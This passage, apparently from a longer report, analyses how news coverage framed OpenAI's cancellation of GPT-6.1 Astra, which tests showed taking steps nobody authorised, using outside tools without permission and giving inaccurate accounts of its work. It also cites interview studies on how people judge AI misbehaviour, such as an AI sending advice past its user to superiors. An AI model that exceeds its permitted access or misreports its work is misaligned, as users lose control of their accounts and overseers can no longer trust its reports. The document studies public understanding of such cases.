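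Journalists told this story in different terms. Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, ran under a headline in which the model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". The article describes hidden actions and the unapproved use of outside tools, but nothing that is obviously cheating. The headline of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, could describe any faulty product, but her article describes the model as "willing" to exceed what people had asked of it. Writers evidently find it hard to describe a model in one consistent way, even for a few paragraphs.

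Here is the same news as a malfunction:

> Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found that it sometimes took steps outside its assigned task and that it reported its work inaccurately. OpenAI has cancelled the October release.

As a decision:

> In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra decided to go beyond its orders and lied about what it had done. OpenAI has cancelled the October release.

And as discretion left by training:

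> OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra to do harder tasks with less help, so the model had to work out many of the steps itself. In tests, it took steps that nobody had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. OpenAI can't fix this by deleting a line of code. The company chose how to train the model, found the problem and has cancelled the October release.

The table sets out how readers might respond. Every entry is a prediction, because nobody appears to have tried these versions on readers.

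| Version | Trust | Blame | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Falls for this model, then recovers when OpenAI announces a fix | The company, as the maker of a faulty product | A repair, and better testing before release |
| Decision | Falls because the model seems to have bad motives, and a fix does little to restore it | The model, and perhaps the company too | Approval of every step, or no AI agents at all |
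| Discretion left by training | Depends on the task and on whether anyone can check the work | The company, for how it trained and tested the model | Limits in code, and a record of what the agent did |

In the hacking experiments, people blamed an AI more when it had chosen the crime, which fits the blame column's prediction for the decision version. But those experiments mainly contrasted the AI with the user, and OpenAI's testers hadn't asked for anything criminal. The prediction for the discretion version looks shakier, because in Lima and colleagues' study, telling people that a hospital's AI had learned without explicit rules made no significant difference to whom they blamed. The sentence about training may therefore not affect anyone's judgement, even if it is the most accurate one in the story.

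The malfunction version has the most serious practical flaw. Because companies usually repair faulty products, a reader may expect OpenAI to find the fault and ship the fixed model a few weeks later. According to Stanciuc, the company instead planned to work on making its next models safer. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't indicated when, or whether, GPT-6.1 Astra could meet its requirements, which would be unusual if the problem were a bug.

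The decision version has the opposite weakness. It prepares readers for more trouble from the model, but makes OpenAI look like a bystander to the model's lying. "Lied" also implies that the model had the truth available and departed from it, which the coverage doesn't establish. "Misreported its work" is true on either view and hardly any longer.

Even in the discretion version, Stanciuc, Gangwar and IANS don't mention whether code was supposed to stop the model from doing what it did, or whether it only had instructions. If, as Gangwar reports, the model used an outside service without permission, then either no code blocked it or the block failed. A company can add a missing block quickly, but if a block failed, it needs to find out how the model got past it. If a reporter had asked Jain which had happened, the answer could have helped readers decide, for instance, which of their own accounts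 to connect to an agent.

IANS came closest to explaining the practical problem. It drew two questions from the story, whether an agent will ask before doing more than its task and whether it will then tell the user clearly what it did. Neither requires a theory of machine minds. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended. IANS pointed out that the reports didn't establish any link between those incidents and GPT-6.1 Astra, a link that a reader with a rebellious character in mind could easily assume.

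Writers can accurately say that some steps are left to the model, and they aren't just softening the news when they do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as able, with suitable tools and access, to find and exploit unknown security flaws "without a person guiding each step", which means that nobody has approved each step either. OpenAI strengthened its protections because of this ability.

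### What people make of an AI that misbehaves

People don't automatically think an AI is lying when it produces something false. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, 28 people looked at invented chats and explained what was happening in them. In one chat, a user planning a trip to Hawaii gets recommendations for a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a flying dog that brings gifts. Fifteen people called this bad behaviour, four called it good, and nine had mixed or unclear views, often because they found it funny and thought the user could tell it was false.

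When people explained what was bad about the chat, they mentioned unintended falsehood 19 times and deception only 7 times. The seven mentions of deception came from five participants, all of whom had also described the suggestions as untrue without implying any intent. The same person could use both descriptions within a few minutes, as one of the car owners did, so the participants didn't divide into those who see a machine and those who see a mind.

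People may have seen the falsehood in the travel chat as a mistake because nobody gains from inventing a flying dog. In another chat, an AI proposed a coin toss in which the user would have to donate to an AI welfare charity if they lost. The AI won three times in a row and insisted that it would never cheat. This time, 20 of the 28 people thought it had behaved badly, and trickery was the most common complaint. Perhaps people suspect a lie when the AI or its owner seems to gain from the falsehood. If so, knowing that GPT-6.1 Astra's reports made its work look better than it was would make readers more likely to think it lied.

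Participants talked even more about intentions when an AI acted without permission. In one chat, an AI in a military setting analysed the weather as its user had asked, but sent its advice to the user's superiors instead. Twenty people judged this bad. Participants used the language of independent action more for this chat than for any other, and one explained that "he was trying to do that for the safety of the team members". The AI had also boasted that its analysis was superior, which made it easy to see as a character. Still, the contrast suggests that readers of the GPT-6.1 Astra story might take the inaccurate reports as errors and the unapproved steps as choices, whatever words the journalist used.

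A chat in which the AI gave absurd advice on structuring a paper complicates the prediction that people blame the maker for a malfunction. Some participants thought that this AI was broken, hacked or badly trained. Yet it was the chat for which they blamed programmers and users least. They may have felt that a fault needs fixing more than it needs a culprit. (More of the complaints were about the AI being pushy or arguing, so it wasn't a pure test of how people treat a malfunction.)

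One researcher interpreted all the interviews, few conservatives took part, and the sample was far too small to show how common any view is. No participant received an explanation of why the AI behaved as it did, so although the study helps show what beliefs people would bring to an explanation, it can't show which explanation would work.

Experiments on that second question are scarce. The closest ones vary how a writer describes an AI system but don't try to teach readers about alignment. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with or without humanlike wording. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions, and the kind of product seemed to matter more. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described an AI that makes pictures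 as either a tool or an agent, and found that the choice affected how people divided responsibility for the result. Wording may therefore affect blame more reliably than trust, but one study was about fictitious products and the other about art, so a journalist can't use either to predict what readers will conclude about a model that exceeds its authority.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give each reader one of the three GPT-6.1 Astra stories at random, then ask for ratings of trust and blame from 0 to 100. The number of readers needed for each version is roughly:

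readers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

Here 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Ratings of Henry's blame in the hacking experiments had a standard deviation of about 35. To detect a difference of 10 points, the researchers would need about 192 readers for each story (2 × 7.84 × 3.5²), or nearly 600 in all.

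The ratings alone wouldn't show whether readers had understood, so researchers should also ask them to make predictions, as a better version of the Searchlight poll would. They could ask whether OpenAI can find the line in its code that made the model misreport its work (no), whether an agent could open a user's email after the user types "don't open my email" (yes), and whether it would matter if the user had never connected the email account (yes). A reader who gets all three right has understood a good deal about alignment, even if they also tell the researcher that the model lied.

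Researchers could usefully ask people again a few weeks later, and watch what they do with a real agent in the meantime. The video about anti-lock brakes had little effect on drivers, but they had no time to think about it. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their email has time to remember an explanation, so this is a fairer test of whether explaining helps.
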